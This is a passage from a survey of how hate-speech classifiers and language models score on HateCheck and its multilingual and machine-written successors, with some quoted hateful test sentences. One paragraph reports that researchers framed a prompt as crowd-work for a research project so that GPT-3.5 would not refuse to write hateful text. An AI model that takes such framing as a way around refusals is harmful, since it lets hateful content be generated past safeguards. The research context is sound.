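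To find the causes of the errors, two of the researchers examined a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from HateXplain and ToxiGen. Depending on the service, counter speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the false alarms, reclaimed slurs for up to 10% and negation for up to 5%. Altered spelling accounted for at most 3% of the misses, and implicit hate for 19% to 28%. These are shares of all errors, not failure rates, so negated hate could cause few errors because few of the posts contain any.

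Most minority group names still raised hate scores when Hartmann and colleagues substituted them for majority group names in Dixon and colleagues' templates and in sentences from HateXplain. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The audit also shows how much a cut-off can matter. Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful ToxiGen text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Yet it missed 75.4% of the hate and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts, so a lower cut-off would have worked much better. On HateCheck in 2020, its main problem had been false alarms. A platform can't assume that a cut-off chosen on one kind of text will suit another, and Hartmann and colleagues found that most providers gave their customers little advice on choosing one.

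*Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) used HateCheck itself to test three systems in April and May 2025. These were Perspective (with the same attribute and cut-off as in 2020), OpenAI's moderation service, and Meta's moderation model, Llama Guard 3. The researchers' employer, Contextual AI, offers a competing system, and one of the researchers, Bertie Vidgen, had helped create HateCheck. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

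| System | Tested by | Hateful cases correct (%) | Non-hateful cases correct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 2020 | Röttger and colleagues | 89.5 | 48.2 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Das and colleagues | 99.7 | 78.6 | 89.2 |
| Perspective, 2025 | Willats and colleagues | 81.2 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, hate category | Willats and colleagues | 80.7 | 97.3 | 89.0 |
| OpenAI moderation, hate categories | Willats and colleagues | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
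| OpenAI moderation, all categories | Willats and colleagues | 100.0 | 64.5 | 82.3 |

Perspective's false alarms fell from about 603 to 249 between the two tests, while its misses rose from about 269 to 482. Jigsaw may have trained it to recognise some harmless uses of hateful words. But giving every text a lower score would also reduce false alarms and increase misses, so the totals are consistent with either explanation.

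When the researchers counted only its two hate categories, OpenAI's service made 23 errors on 3,728 cases, all false alarms. When they counted a flag in any category, it flagged 413 of the 1,165 non-hateful cases. Some of those flags may be correct, since HateCheck labels an insult to an individual non-hateful, while a moderation service may reasonably call it harassment. A platform that removes everything the service flags would still get the results in the last row of the table.

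Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, and is offering customers no help in moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It is unclear whether SiftNinja still operates, and none of the later audits described here included it.

### Language models in 2026

The most recent HateCheck results come from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models that are cheap enough for developers to use on large amounts of text: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four come from Chinese companies, so the results may not hold for American models. With the basic prompt, which named the task and the two labels but didn't define hate speech, balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% for MiniMax to 96.6% for DeepSeek.

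Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about the definition of hate speech. All four models mislabelled the same 26 cases, compared with the about 2.7 that Wang and Song would have expected if the models' errors were independent within each functional test. Of these 26 cases, 24 abuse an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such abuse non-hateful, but the models evidently apply a broader definition.

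The errors on hate against women are harder to excuse. Wang and Song used the 421 templates that exist in identical versions for all seven groups. They calculated the excess error for a group *g* as

Δ*g* = (1/|*T*|) Σ*t* [*e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/6) Σ*h*≠*g* *e*(*t*, *h*)]

where *T* is the set of templates and *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model mislabels template *t* when it names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. For each template, the formula compares the error for one group with the average error for the other six. On the hateful templates, Hy4's excess error for women was 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 11.2) and DeepSeek's was 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6). GLM's was 1.6, and MiniMax showed no clear gap. These are much smaller than B-D's gap in 2020, but they appear in models that score around 96% overall.

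The models also had to give a short reason for each label. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand [IDENTITY] like you" hateful when it named trans people, citing hostility to the group. When the sentence named women, Hy4 called it "personal dislike toward a specific individual" and labelled it non-hateful. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates on which Hy4 missed hate against women. The contrast remained when the prompt included HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its label. Even so, a different definition of hate speech cannot justify these errors, because Hy4 applied different standards to sentences that differed only in the group named.

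Classification of counter speech has improved a great deal, though not everywhere. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases that quote hate to condemn it, a pass rate of 84.4%, compared with 41.0% for ChatGPT in 2023 and 15.6% for Perspective in 2020. Its explanations often identified the text as quoting someone but still gave the quoted words as the reason for flagging it. Checking such a model's reported confidence would not catch many of these mistakes, since MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of all its errors.

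Reclaimed slurs still cause false positives. GLM flagged 13 of the 125 non-hateful cases about Black people, and eight of those 13 were among the 19 cases that contain a reclaimed slur.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 texts that were less tidy than HateCheck's cases. Each contained one of three slurs, and about half came directly from Twitter. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each text. The researchers tested four moderation systems, among them Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's current moderation model, and four general language models, including GPT-4o, with Perspective as a baseline. No system reliably agreed with the community's judgments, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation had no consistent advantage.

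Most of those models are a generation or more older than the ones Wang and Song tested, so newer models may do better. The comparison also puts some of the moderation systems at a disadvantage, because Chance and Chang counted any warning from Llama Guard 3 as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, even though the model may have flagged something else in the text. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a high HateCheck score as proof that a system can handle reclaimed slurs on a platform.

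Wang and Song also tried a score close to contrast consistency, the stricter measure that Gardner and colleagues had proposed. They used 2,046 pairs of linked HateCheck cases, including 600 in which the correct label changes between the two cases. The share of pairs with both labels right was always within 0.008 of the product of the two separate accuracies. For models this accurate, scoring pairs adds little to the ordinary pass rates. But when Hy4 missed a hateful sentence about women, it tended to miss the misspelled version as well, which suggests a consistent bias rather than random slips.

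### Have the models already seen the test?

HateCheck's cases and labels have been on the public internet for more than five years. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so a recent model's training data may include them, a problem researchers call contamination. That would amount to accidental training on the test suite, and a high score could then reflect memorisation rather than skill.

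Keeping HateCheck cases out of training data would be difficult. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. According to *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), another benchmark, HateModerate, was built partly from HateCheck cases. A developer who removed the original HateCheck files could easily miss such copies.

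Outsiders can rarely determine whether a model's training data included the test cases. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that this is hardest for closed models, whose developers do not disclose their training data. One common method looks for texts to which a model assigns unusually high probability, which can suggest that it was trained on them, but this signal is often weak in modern language models. None of the HateCheck studies described here tested for contamination directly.

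Willats and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether models have memorised HateCheck. They put three new groups (Trump voters, furries and homeless people) into its templates, making 460 new cases for each. A model that had only memorised the original sentences should do badly on these. But OpenAI's service, using its hate categories, labelled 99.1% of the cases about homeless people correctly, so memory of the exact sentences can't explain its success. It could still have learned the wording of the templates, which stayed the same.

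Its accuracy on Trump voters fell to 85.2%, and Perspective's F1 score across all three groups fell from 0.851 to 0.143. These drops are weak evidence of memorisation, because many definitions of hate speech do not protect the new groups. A classifier that follows such a definition should not flag abuse against them.

If Hy4 had memorised every case with its label, it would not have failed the version about women while passing the other six. ChatGPT's 41.0% on quoted hate makes complete memorisation unlikely for that model too. Partial contamination would be much harder to detect and could have raised any of the recent scores by an unknown amount. New sentences that test the same behaviours in different words would be a better check than new group names in the old templates.

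## Test suites for other languages, before and after ordinary fine-tuning

HateCheck tests classifiers on English sentences. To test the same behaviours in another language, researchers need realistic sentences in that language about groups that people attack where it is spoken. Three test suites provide such sentences for 17 languages and dialects. Researchers have used these suites to test models after fine-tuning them on ordinary posts. The fine-tuning often raised the overall score, but where the results for individual tests are clear, most models became worse at recognising counter speech.

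### Adapting the tests

*Multilingual HateCheck* has 36,582 cases in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, 69.7% of them hateful. For each language, one native speaker who had worked on hate speech wrote the cases, starting from the English ones but free to change them. The speakers had to be most inventive with idioms, slurs and swear words.

Templates are harder to fill in some languages than in English. A German group name changes with gender, number and its role in the sentence, so "the Jew" is "der Jude" as a subject but "den Juden" as an object. The German templates therefore have separate slots for the different forms. A single slot would have produced ungrammatical sentences, and a classifier might have failed because of the bad grammar rather than the behaviour under test.

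The suite covers seven protected groups in each language, chosen for their relevance to the places where people speak it. Women appear in all ten sets. Only the Hindi set includes lower-caste people, while the Portuguese and Spanish sets include Indigenous people. The suite has no tests for reclaimed slurs, so it can't show whether classifiers misclassify them in these languages, as they still do in English.

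The spelling tests depend on the writing system. Chinese characters have no neighbouring letters to swap, so the Mandarin tests disguise words in other ways. One test replaces a character with another that sounds the same, such as the character for "sand" in place of the one for "kill". Another splits a character into its component parts, and a third uses Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. The Arabic tests include Arabizi, an informal spelling in Latin letters and digits. As in English, the spelling tests have no harmless counterparts.

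Three native speakers checked each case. In French, at least two of the three disagreed with the expert's label on 21.2% of cases, compared with 11.5% in Mandarin and 0.7% in Italian. Unlike the team behind the English suite, the multilingual team kept all its disputed cases, because its language experts blamed most of the disagreement on annotators who had not followed the guidelines. For instance, annotators often labelled abuse of unprotected targets as hateful, much as the language models of 2026 did in English. This explanation is plausible, but each language had only one expert, so the French results need extra caution. The team published the annotators' labels, so users can leave out the disputed cases.

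### A model trained in three languages and tested in ten

The team used the suite to test XLM-T, a multilingual language model pre-trained on 198 million tweets in more than 30 languages. They fine-tuned it on labelled tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. On held-out tweets from the same collections, its macro F1 was 84.7 in Spanish, 76.3 in Italian and 73.3 in Portuguese. On the test suite, its macro F1 was 69.5, 69.6 and 68.5 in those languages, and ranged from 58.1 to 71.5 across all ten languages.

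A program that flagged every case as hateful would have a macro F1 of about 41, so XLM-T had learned something. But that program's F1 for the hateful label alone would be 82, and XLM-T's ranged from 76.1 to 83.5. XLM-T's advantage was that it left some harmless cases unflagged, though how well it did this varied a lot between languages and tests.

| Language | Macro F1 | Hate containing a negation, correct (%) | Negated hate, correct (%) | Counter speech that quotes hate, correct (%) | Positive mentions of a group, correct (%) |
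|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 71.5 | 72.1 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 75.7 |
| Italian | 69.6 | 72.9 | 33.6 | 37.9 | 81.4 |
| Portuguese | 68.5 | 82.1 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 67.1 |
| Arabic | 59.4 | 89.3 | 17.9 | 10.3 | 47.6 |
| Hindi | 58.1 | 87.9 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 40.0 |

In every language, including those it was trained in, the model got fewer than half of the negated hateful statements right. In Portuguese, it flagged 82.1% of hateful sentences containing a negation and 80.7% of harmless sentences containing one, so it barely told them apart. It did better in Mandarin, for which it had no labelled examples. The same failure in so many languages suggests that it doesn't come from a quirk of English or of one English dataset.

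*Multilingual HateCheck* suggests that what a model learns from labelled posts transfers best between related languages. This would explain the results for French, which is close to the three training languages, but not those for Mandarin. The paper suggests that the model may have done well in Mandarin because it saw more Mandarin than Hindi or Arabic before fine-tuning. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, since the cases are not literal translations of each other.

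The cut-off may also suit some languages better than others. The model flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish. In Spanish, it let through about 99% of harmless swearing but caught only about 43% of hateful slurs, even though Spanish was one of its training languages. A platform that used one model for many languages might need a separate cut-off for each.

The most useful evidence on whether fine-tuning fixes the failures comes from comparing the model trained on all three languages with models trained on only one. Adding the Spanish and Portuguese tweets to the Italian ones raised the score on held-out Italian tweets from 73.2 to 76.3, and the score on the Italian test cases from 53.6 to 69.6. In Portuguese, the model trained on all three languages scored 2.0 points lower than the Portuguese-only model on held-out tweets but 4.3 points higher on the test cases.

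One possible reason is that the Italian collection counts only hate against immigrants, Muslims and Roma, while the Italian tests also cover other groups, including women, gay people and disabled people. A model could do well on the held-out tweets without learning to recognise hate against these other groups. Tweets in the other two languages included examples of such hate, but they also increased the amount of training data, and the team didn't test the two effects separately.

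### Machine translation and local law

Hiring an expert to write thousands of cases limits how many languages a team can cover. Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) used machine translation to help build *SGHateCheck*, which covers four languages used in Singapore: Singlish (the local colloquial English), Malay, Tamil and Mandarin. ChatGPT and Google Translate drafted translations of the English templates into the first three, and at least two bilingual translators per language accepted, corrected or replaced the drafts. For Mandarin, the translators revised the templates from *Multilingual HateCheck*.

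The translators accepted 454 machine-translated templates in Malay and wrote 209 themselves. They accepted a smaller share in Tamil, keeping 254 and writing 227. Some sentences had no equivalent. For example, Malay has no direct counterpart to "f*ck", so "You should f*ck off forever" became a sentence that means roughly "die forever". The new sentence is still abusive, but it may not test quite the same thing, because the original belongs to a test for swearing and the replacement also wishes someone dead.

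The Singapore team used two local laws, the Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act and section 298A of the Penal Code, as a guide to which groups count as protected. Local experts then helped choose the specific groups and slurs. Annotators checked 10,926 of the 21,152 cases, and the team kept the 10,394 for which a majority agreed with the intended label.

In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), from the same university group, extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, translating 655 templates into each language. For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, translators and sociolinguistic experts first agreed on a translation of one template for each of the 22 functional tests. Two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then translated another hundred templates using those translations as examples. The translators corrected the results, which then served as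 examples for translating the rest.

The protected groups follow each country's laws and regulations, as interpreted by two local experts. The suite covers people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, vulnerable workers in Thailand, and disability in every country except Indonesia. Röttger described the same quasi-legal approach for HateCheck. Ng and colleagues acknowledge its main weakness, which is that law can be slow to recognise vulnerable groups. Because the groups differ by country, a classifier's scores in Thai and Indonesian measure protection for different sets of people.

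Native speakers then found faults that someone translating a template could easily miss. A Vietnamese template about refusing to date members of a group made no sense as hate speech when the group was children. Some Thai slurs weren't rude enough to make the sentence hateful. A common Indonesian word for "and" sounded too formal to annotators from Jakarta but not to those from Surabaya.

Three people judged each of 16,415 cases, and the team kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and raised no objection to the wording. This filter is much stricter than the one in *Multilingual HateCheck*. It makes a model's errors easier to interpret, but it also removes sentences that native speakers disagree about, which are probably among the harder ones for a model too. The team also had a language model write a separate set of cases, but the results below use only the human-validated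 ones.

None of the tests deliberately mixes languages within a sentence, which Ng and colleagues call an important gap to fill. People in Southeast Asia often combine English with Tagalog or Indonesian online, sometimes to evade moderation.

### Scores before fine-tuning

Ng and colleagues tested twelve language models on the four new sets and the four from Singapore. Their prompt defined hate speech, listed the protected groups and asked for a one-word label. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, had F1 scores between 80.2 in Thai and 89.0 in Indonesian. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranged from 74.8 to 84.6. Nine smaller models, which anyone can download and fine-tune, ranged from 53.8 to 83.1.

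In the seven languages with clear results for single tests, o3-mini correctly labelled 86% to 100% of negated hateful statements, far more than XLM-T did, though the two models were tested mostly in different languages. But o3-mini got only 12% to 39% right on counter speech that quotes hate, and 17% to 57% on counter speech that refers to it. The smaller models varied more. On negated hate, their scores ranged from 3% (Llama 3.1 8B in Tamil) to 91% (Google's Gemma 2 9B in Vietnamese).

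DeepSeek's chat model shows why accuracy on harmless text should be read alongside accuracy on hateful text. In Tagalog, it correctly labelled 99% of negated hate and 86% of counter speech that refers to hate as harmless, partly because it flagged less text overall. But it missed 43% of openly hostile statements about protected groups, which o3-mini almost always caught.

The newest of these models is nearly two years old. Newer models are much better at recognising counter speech in English, so current ones may also do better in these languages.

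### Fine-tuning on posts from other languages

Both Singapore projects also fine-tuned models on ordinary labelled posts. Unlike in behaviour-aware training, nobody chose or wrote these examples to match the functional tests, so the results show how much a model can gain on a test suite from labelled posts alone.

For the earlier project, Ng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on English posts, then fine-tuned the same five on a mixture of English, Mandarin and Malay posts. Three of the models trained on English posts were about 84% accurate on held-out posts. The table shows the average results for all five on the test suite.

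| Language of the tests | English training: hateful / non-hateful correct (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Mixed training: hateful / non-hateful correct (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 27.7 / 95.2 | 61.5 | 45.5 / 84.2 | 64.9 |
| Malay | 8.7 / 99.1 | 53.9 | 50.2 / 70.5 | 60.4 |
| Mandarin | 6.0 / 99.6 | 52.8 | 63.6 / 62.4 | 63.0 |
| Tamil | 0.8 / 98.6 | 49.7 | 5.8 / 96.5 | 51.2 |

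After training on English posts, the models missed most of the hate even in Singlish, the closest of the four test languages to English. One of the five models, SEA-LION, flagged very little, which lowered the averages. When Mandarin and Malay posts were added to the training data, the share of Mandarin hate that the models caught rose more than tenfold, but they wrongly flagged over a third of the harmless Mandarin cases. Balanced accuracy rose by 10.2 points in Mandarin and 6.5 in Malay. The models became somewhat better at distinguishing hate from harmless text and much more likely to flag either. Results for Tamil, which had no training posts, hardly improved.

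### Nine models before and after

In the later, larger experiment, Ng and colleagues fine-tuned the nine smaller models on 43,913 posts and comments from existing datasets, using about 5,000 for most languages. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The changes below are differences between each model's F1 score before and after fine-tuning, averaged over the nine models.

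| Language | Hateful share of training posts (%) | Models that improved | Average change in F1 | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 50.0 | 8 | +7.5 | SeaLion, +15.7 | Ministral, −0.4 |
| Tamil | 50.0 | 9 | +6.4 | SeaLLM, +13.0 | none |
| Vietnamese | 50.0 | 9 | +5.8 | Pangea, +9.1 | none |
| Singlish | 50.0 | 7 | +5.1 | Gemma, +11.7 | Llama 3B, −3.8 |
| Thai | 42.3 | 7 | +2.6 | Pangea, +8.9 | Llama 3B, −5.0 |
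| Malay | 38.6 | 6 | +0.7 | SeaLLM, +6.4 | Seagem, −6.5 |
| Indonesian | 29.1 | 3 | −1.8 | Llama 8B, +6.1 | Ministral, −10.0 |
| Mandarin | 50.0 | 2 | −5.4 | Llama 8B, +2.3 | Gemma, −12.0 |

Scores improved after fine-tuning in 51 of the 72 combinations of model and language. The same model could improve in one language and get worse in another. Gemma rose from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish, above the 83.1 that o3-mini scored without fine-tuning, but fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin.

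The biggest gain was SeaLion's in Tagalog, where F1 rose by 15.7 points. SeaLion is a version of Meta's Llama that AI Singapore trained further on Southeast Asian languages. Fine-tuning raised the share of hateful Tagalog cases it caught from about 60% to 97%, but lowered its pass rate on the five largest non-hateful tests from about 73% to 45%. These figures are approximate because they weight each test by the number of cases that annotators checked. Balanced accuracy therefore rose by only about five points, much less than F1. SeaLion did worse on every non-hateful test, including neutral statements about protected groups, where its pass rate fell from 99% to 71%.

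SeaLLM's gain in Tamil, by contrast, came from flagging less. Before fine-tuning, it flagged nearly everything. It caught all the hate that contained swearing, but labelled only 23% of harmless swearing correctly. Afterwards, it caught 58% of that hate and labelled 90% of the harmless swearing correctly. Since the other model improved its score by flagging more, a higher F1 score after fine-tuning doesn't by itself mean that a model has learned to handle any particular behaviour.

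### Counter speech after fine-tuning

The results for single tests in Tagalog, Vietnamese and Mandarin are clear enough to compare before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows two of the nine models.

| Pass rate before → after (%) | Openly hostile statements | Counter speech that quotes hate | Counter speech that refers to hate | Negated hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLion, Tagalog | 58 → 100 | 41 → 7 | 55 → 0 | 73 → 49 |
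| Gemma, Tagalog | 89 → 95 | 39 → 25 | 39 → 1 | 63 → 63 |
| SeaLion, Vietnamese | 71 → 99 | 28 → 0 | 37 → 10 | 85 → 77 |
| Gemma, Vietnamese | 96 → 100 | 17 → 22 | 27 → 55 | 91 → 90 |
| SeaLion, Mandarin | 77 → 99 | 46 → 0 | 36 → 1 | 80 → 68 |
| Gemma, Mandarin | 91 → 87 | 44 → 7 | 40 → 6 | 75 → 68 |

In Mandarin, all nine models became worse at recognising counter speech that quotes hate, and eight became worse at recognising counter speech that refers to it. In Vietnamese, six of the nine got worse on each of the two tests, even though every model's overall score rose. Ng and colleagues list Vietnamese among the languages in which fine-tuning clearly helped with counter speech, but their results show this only for some models. They also describe fewer false positives after fine-tuning, especially in Tagalog, which is hard to reconcile with SeaLion's results.

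Some of the changes were real improvements. In Vietnamese, eight of the nine models became more accurate on positive statements about protected groups, and nearly all of them also caught more hate. A change in how readily a model flags text can't produce both effects. Gemma also roughly doubled its pass rate on counter speech that refers to hate. On negated hate in Vietnamese, five models improved and four got slightly or clearly worse.

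The contrast between positive mentions and counter speech makes sense if the training posts contain many harmless mentions of groups but little counter speech. A model trained on such posts can learn that a group name alone doesn't make a post hateful, but that a group name next to hostile words nearly always does. Counter speech contains both a group name and hostile words, so the model may label it hateful. Ng and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The same pattern would also explain why scores on counter speech fall when models get better at catching open hate, but nobody counted the counter speech in the training posts or tried adding more.

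### Why some languages got worse

The paper suggests several causes for the losses, which the results support to different degrees. The first is label imbalance, meaning too few hateful training posts compared with non-hateful ones. The three languages with unbalanced samples (Thai, Malay and Indonesian) gained less on average than Tagalog, Tamil, Vietnamese and Singlish. But Mandarin, which had equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful posts, lost the most. The paper also says that performance declined in Thai and Malay, although seven of the nine models improved in Thai and six improved in Malay.

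Ng and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning made models forget some of what they knew about a language or its spelling. If SeaLion had broadly forgotten Mandarin, it should have become worse at recognising open hostility, but it improved from 77% to 99%. More selective forgetting is possible, since six of the nine models became worse at recognising implicit hate in Mandarin, with Mistral's Ministral falling from 96% to 63%. But these declines could also have happened because the training posts contained mostly open abuse.

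A third explanation is that the training posts contained too few examples of the disguised spellings in the Mandarin tests. Seven models improved on the Singlish tests, which also contain many disguised spellings, but misspelled English words may be more common in the training posts than split Chinese characters. The published breakdown is not enough to test this explanation, because it has no rows labelled as spelling tests, and some Mandarin rows contain values that are impossible given the stated number of cases.

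Differences between the datasets may matter as much as any of these causes. The Mandarin posts come from a collection labelled for offensive language rather than hate speech. The Tamil comments come from a sentiment analysis dataset with no clear target groups, but all nine models improved in Tamil. The models probably learned little from these comments about which groups are protected, but training on them could have corrected a strong tendency to flag too much or too little, as SeaLLM's results suggest.

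Researchers would have to change one thing at a time to separate these causes, for example by training on the same Mandarin posts in different proportions or by adding counter speech to an otherwise identical set. Training on ordinary posts raised the model's overall score by 15.7 points even though its pass rate on one kind of counter speech fell from 55% to zero. A higher overall score after training on test cases is therefore weak evidence that the training fixed the model's failures. A fair test of such behaviour-aware training needs a comparison model trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and separate results for hateful and non-hateful cases.

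## Tests written by language models and tests with revised labels

Templated test cases are short and repetitive, and few read like real posts. They also leave out themes specific to the abuse of particular groups. *GPT-HateCheck* gives the examples of sexuality in abuse of trans people and crime in abuse of immigrants. A classifier could pass every templated test about immigrants and still miss a post that calls them all criminals. Language models can write more varied cases, but people who checked such cases often found that they did not test the intended behaviour.

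### One model to write, another to check

For *GPT-HateCheck*, Yiping Jin, Leo Wanner and Alexander Shvets had GPT-3.5 write new cases about HateCheck's seven groups. They covered 24 of the 29 functionalities, omitting the five spelling tests because they are not specific to hate speech. They told GPT-3.5 to act as a crowd worker writing messages of varied style and length for a research project, mentioning research so that the model would not refuse. They then asked for messages that fit an instruction, such as "express strong negative emotions against [IDENTITY]".

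For some functionalities, HateCheck's definition worked as the instruction. For others, the researchers reworded it, added a HateCheck case as an example or supplied a list of slurs. They adjusted the prompts using a few cases about Black people, then applied the same prompts to every group. They generated about 40 cases for each combination of group and functionality.

GPT-3.5 did not always follow the instructions, so a second model checked its output using natural language inference, which means judging whether one text implies another. For negated hate, the model first checked whether "That text contains a negation" was true of the case. A program then deleted the negating words, and the model checked whether the rest contained hate speech against the group. "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" should pass both checks. The filter rejected "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered" because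 it contains no negation. In all, filtering reduced the number of cases from 5,874 to 4,731.

Some filters and prompts did not match the tests they were written for. The filter for reclaimed slurs checked that a text was about the speaker or the speaker's group and was not negative, but not that it contained a slur. The list of slurs for trans people also included the word "trans". As a result, "I love being a proud trans individual!" appears in the suite under reclaimed slurs. The prompt for abuse of unprotected groups specified "non-minority groups", which is a different category. One resulting case that calls for the eradication of heterosexuals is labelled non-hateful, although HateCheck's definition treats sexual orientation as a protected characteristic.

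### How people rated the cases

Crowd workers rated all 795 unfiltered cases about trans people and 156 cases with no protected target, with three workers judging each case. A doctoral student with expertise in the field also judged whether the cases matched their functionality.

| Cases that matched the intention (%) | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Label, judged by crowd workers | 91.5 | 92.7 |
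| Functionality, judged by crowd workers | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Functionality, judged by the expert | 83.3 | 88.6 |

Even after filtering, crowd workers rejected the label of about one case in 14. In HateCheck's original validation, by contrast, at least four of five annotators confirmed the label of 99.4% of cases. The filter removed about a fifth of the cases but raised agreement on the label by only 1.2 points, so most of the cases it removed must have had the right label.

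The functionality ratings are less certain. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for the crowd workers' labels but only 0.05 for their functionality ratings, barely better than chance. The expert's figures are more plausible, but they come from one person.

The new cases were more varied than HateCheck's. The researchers measured repetition with self-BLEU, which scores how much each case shares its word sequences with the others. For sequences of up to four words, the new suite scored 0.59 and HateCheck scored 0.76. The researchers also report that the new cases are more natural, because their perplexity was 21.5, compared with 67.5 for HateCheck. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. Text written by one language model tends to be easy for another to predict, while slang and typing errors make real posts harder to predict. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence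 that the cases resemble real posts.

### What the templates had missed

The researchers ran both suites on HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities and then fine-tuned to detect offensive language. On 10 of the 13 tests of hateful content, HateBERT was less accurate on the machine-written cases than on HateCheck's. The gap reached about 30 percentage points for hate in a later clause, hate containing a negation and hate phrased as a question.

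Many of the hateful cases that HateBERT missed contain no slur or swear word. One is a question about whether gay people can see that their relationships are unnatural, and another is a claim that Black people rely on welfare instead of working. A classifier that depends on openly hostile words can miss such cases and still do well on HateCheck's templates.

But HateBERT did better on the machine-written cases than on HateCheck in seven of the 11 non-hateful tests. On a scale from 0 (non-hateful) to 1 (hateful), its average prediction for hateful cases was 0.91 on HateCheck and 0.77 on the new suite. For non-hateful cases, the averages were 0.63 and 0.36. The difference between hateful and non-hateful cases was therefore larger on the new suite (0.41) than on HateCheck (0.28). HateBERT missed more hate on the new suite but raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because the new cases contain fewer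 of the words that raise its predictions.

Jin, Wanner and Shvets also tried a HateBERT model fine-tuned on ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate. Its macro F1 on the new suite was 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the original model. They concluded that learning to detect implicit hate is not enough to do well on their cases. However, the ToxiGen model labelled most cases non-hateful, so the low score may be partly due to a badly chosen cut-off for labelling a case hateful.

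Some of the failed cases are also filed under the wrong test. One case that HateBERT missed is a question about why women bother with careers when they should be finding a husband. The suite lists it under strong negative emotion, next to sentences like "I hate [IDENTITY]", but it fits better under implicit derogation or hate phrased as a question. A developer who looked only at the pass rate might conclude that HateBERT misses open hatred, when in this case it missed politely worded sexism.

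### The right label in the wrong test

Ng and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Besides the human-validated cases in *SEAHateCheck*, they produced 19,802 "silver" cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They gave a language model three to five validated cases for one functional test and one group, then asked for ten more in casual local language. Excluding Thai, the new cases averaged 15.6 words and the templated ones 10.4.

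Three native speakers per language rated a sample of 100 cases.

| Cases that met each criterion (%) | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended label | 83 | 80 | 85 | 91 |
| Intended group | 87 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| Natural wording | 71 | 82 | 89 | 99 |
| Intended functional test | 47 | 61 | 70 | 65 |

With samples this small, each figure could be off by as much as 10 points. The raters also disagreed with each other much more about functionality than about labels. But they agreed well on a set of control cases, which suggests that many of the silver cases were ambiguous. The gap was even wider for the team's Singlish silver cases, of which 92% matched the intended label and 44% matched the intended test. Ng and colleagues also report that 72% of the Indonesian cases met every quality criterion, including the right functional test, which is impossible if only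 47% matched the test.

A case with the right label is still useful for measuring overall accuracy. For diagnosis, it can be misleading. If a share *m* of the cases in a functional test really test the functionality, the measured pass rate is

*m* × *p* + (1 − *m*) × *q*

where *p* is the classifier's pass rate on the matching cases and *q* its pass rate on the rest. Suppose that only 47% of the cases in a test for negated hate contain negated hate, and the others are simple friendly statements. A classifier that passes 10% of the negated cases and 95% of the friendly ones would score 55%, so a nearly complete failure would look like a moderate weakness. If a repair then raised its pass rate on negated hate from 10% to 50%, the measured score would rise by only 19 points.

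Wrong labels can make a classifier look worse than it is. OpenAI's o3-mini had F1 scores 2.7 to 7.8 points lower on the silver cases than on the validated ones. Ng and colleagues suggest that the silver cases reveal weaknesses that templated cases miss, and some may. But a fifth of the intended labels in Tagalog are wrong, so even a classifier that always agreed with the native speakers would lose points there.

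### What refusals leave out

Developers train many language models to refuse requests for hateful text. Ng and colleagues used SEA-LION v2.1 to write their cases because it refused less often than Ministral, but they warn that its safeguards may still have skewed the set. Jin, Wanner and Shvets briefly tried Llama 2 and found that it tended to avoid writing anything related to hate speech.

Refusals are unlikely to be random. A model probably refuses requests for violent threats more often than requests for mild stereotypes, so a test for threats may end up with mostly mild or vague threats. The model may also refuse more often for some groups than for others, which would make comparisons between groups unfair. Rating the finished cases can't reveal either problem, because the raters never see the cases the model refused to write.

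Filtering can also skew a suite. For several hateful tests, *GPT-HateCheck* kept a case only if the second model detected hate speech in it. This would remove hate too subtle for that model to detect, which may be the hate most worth testing. The filter also made coverage of the groups unequal. GPT-3.5 generated between 795 and 829 cases about each group, but the final suite has 741 about Black people and 606 about women.

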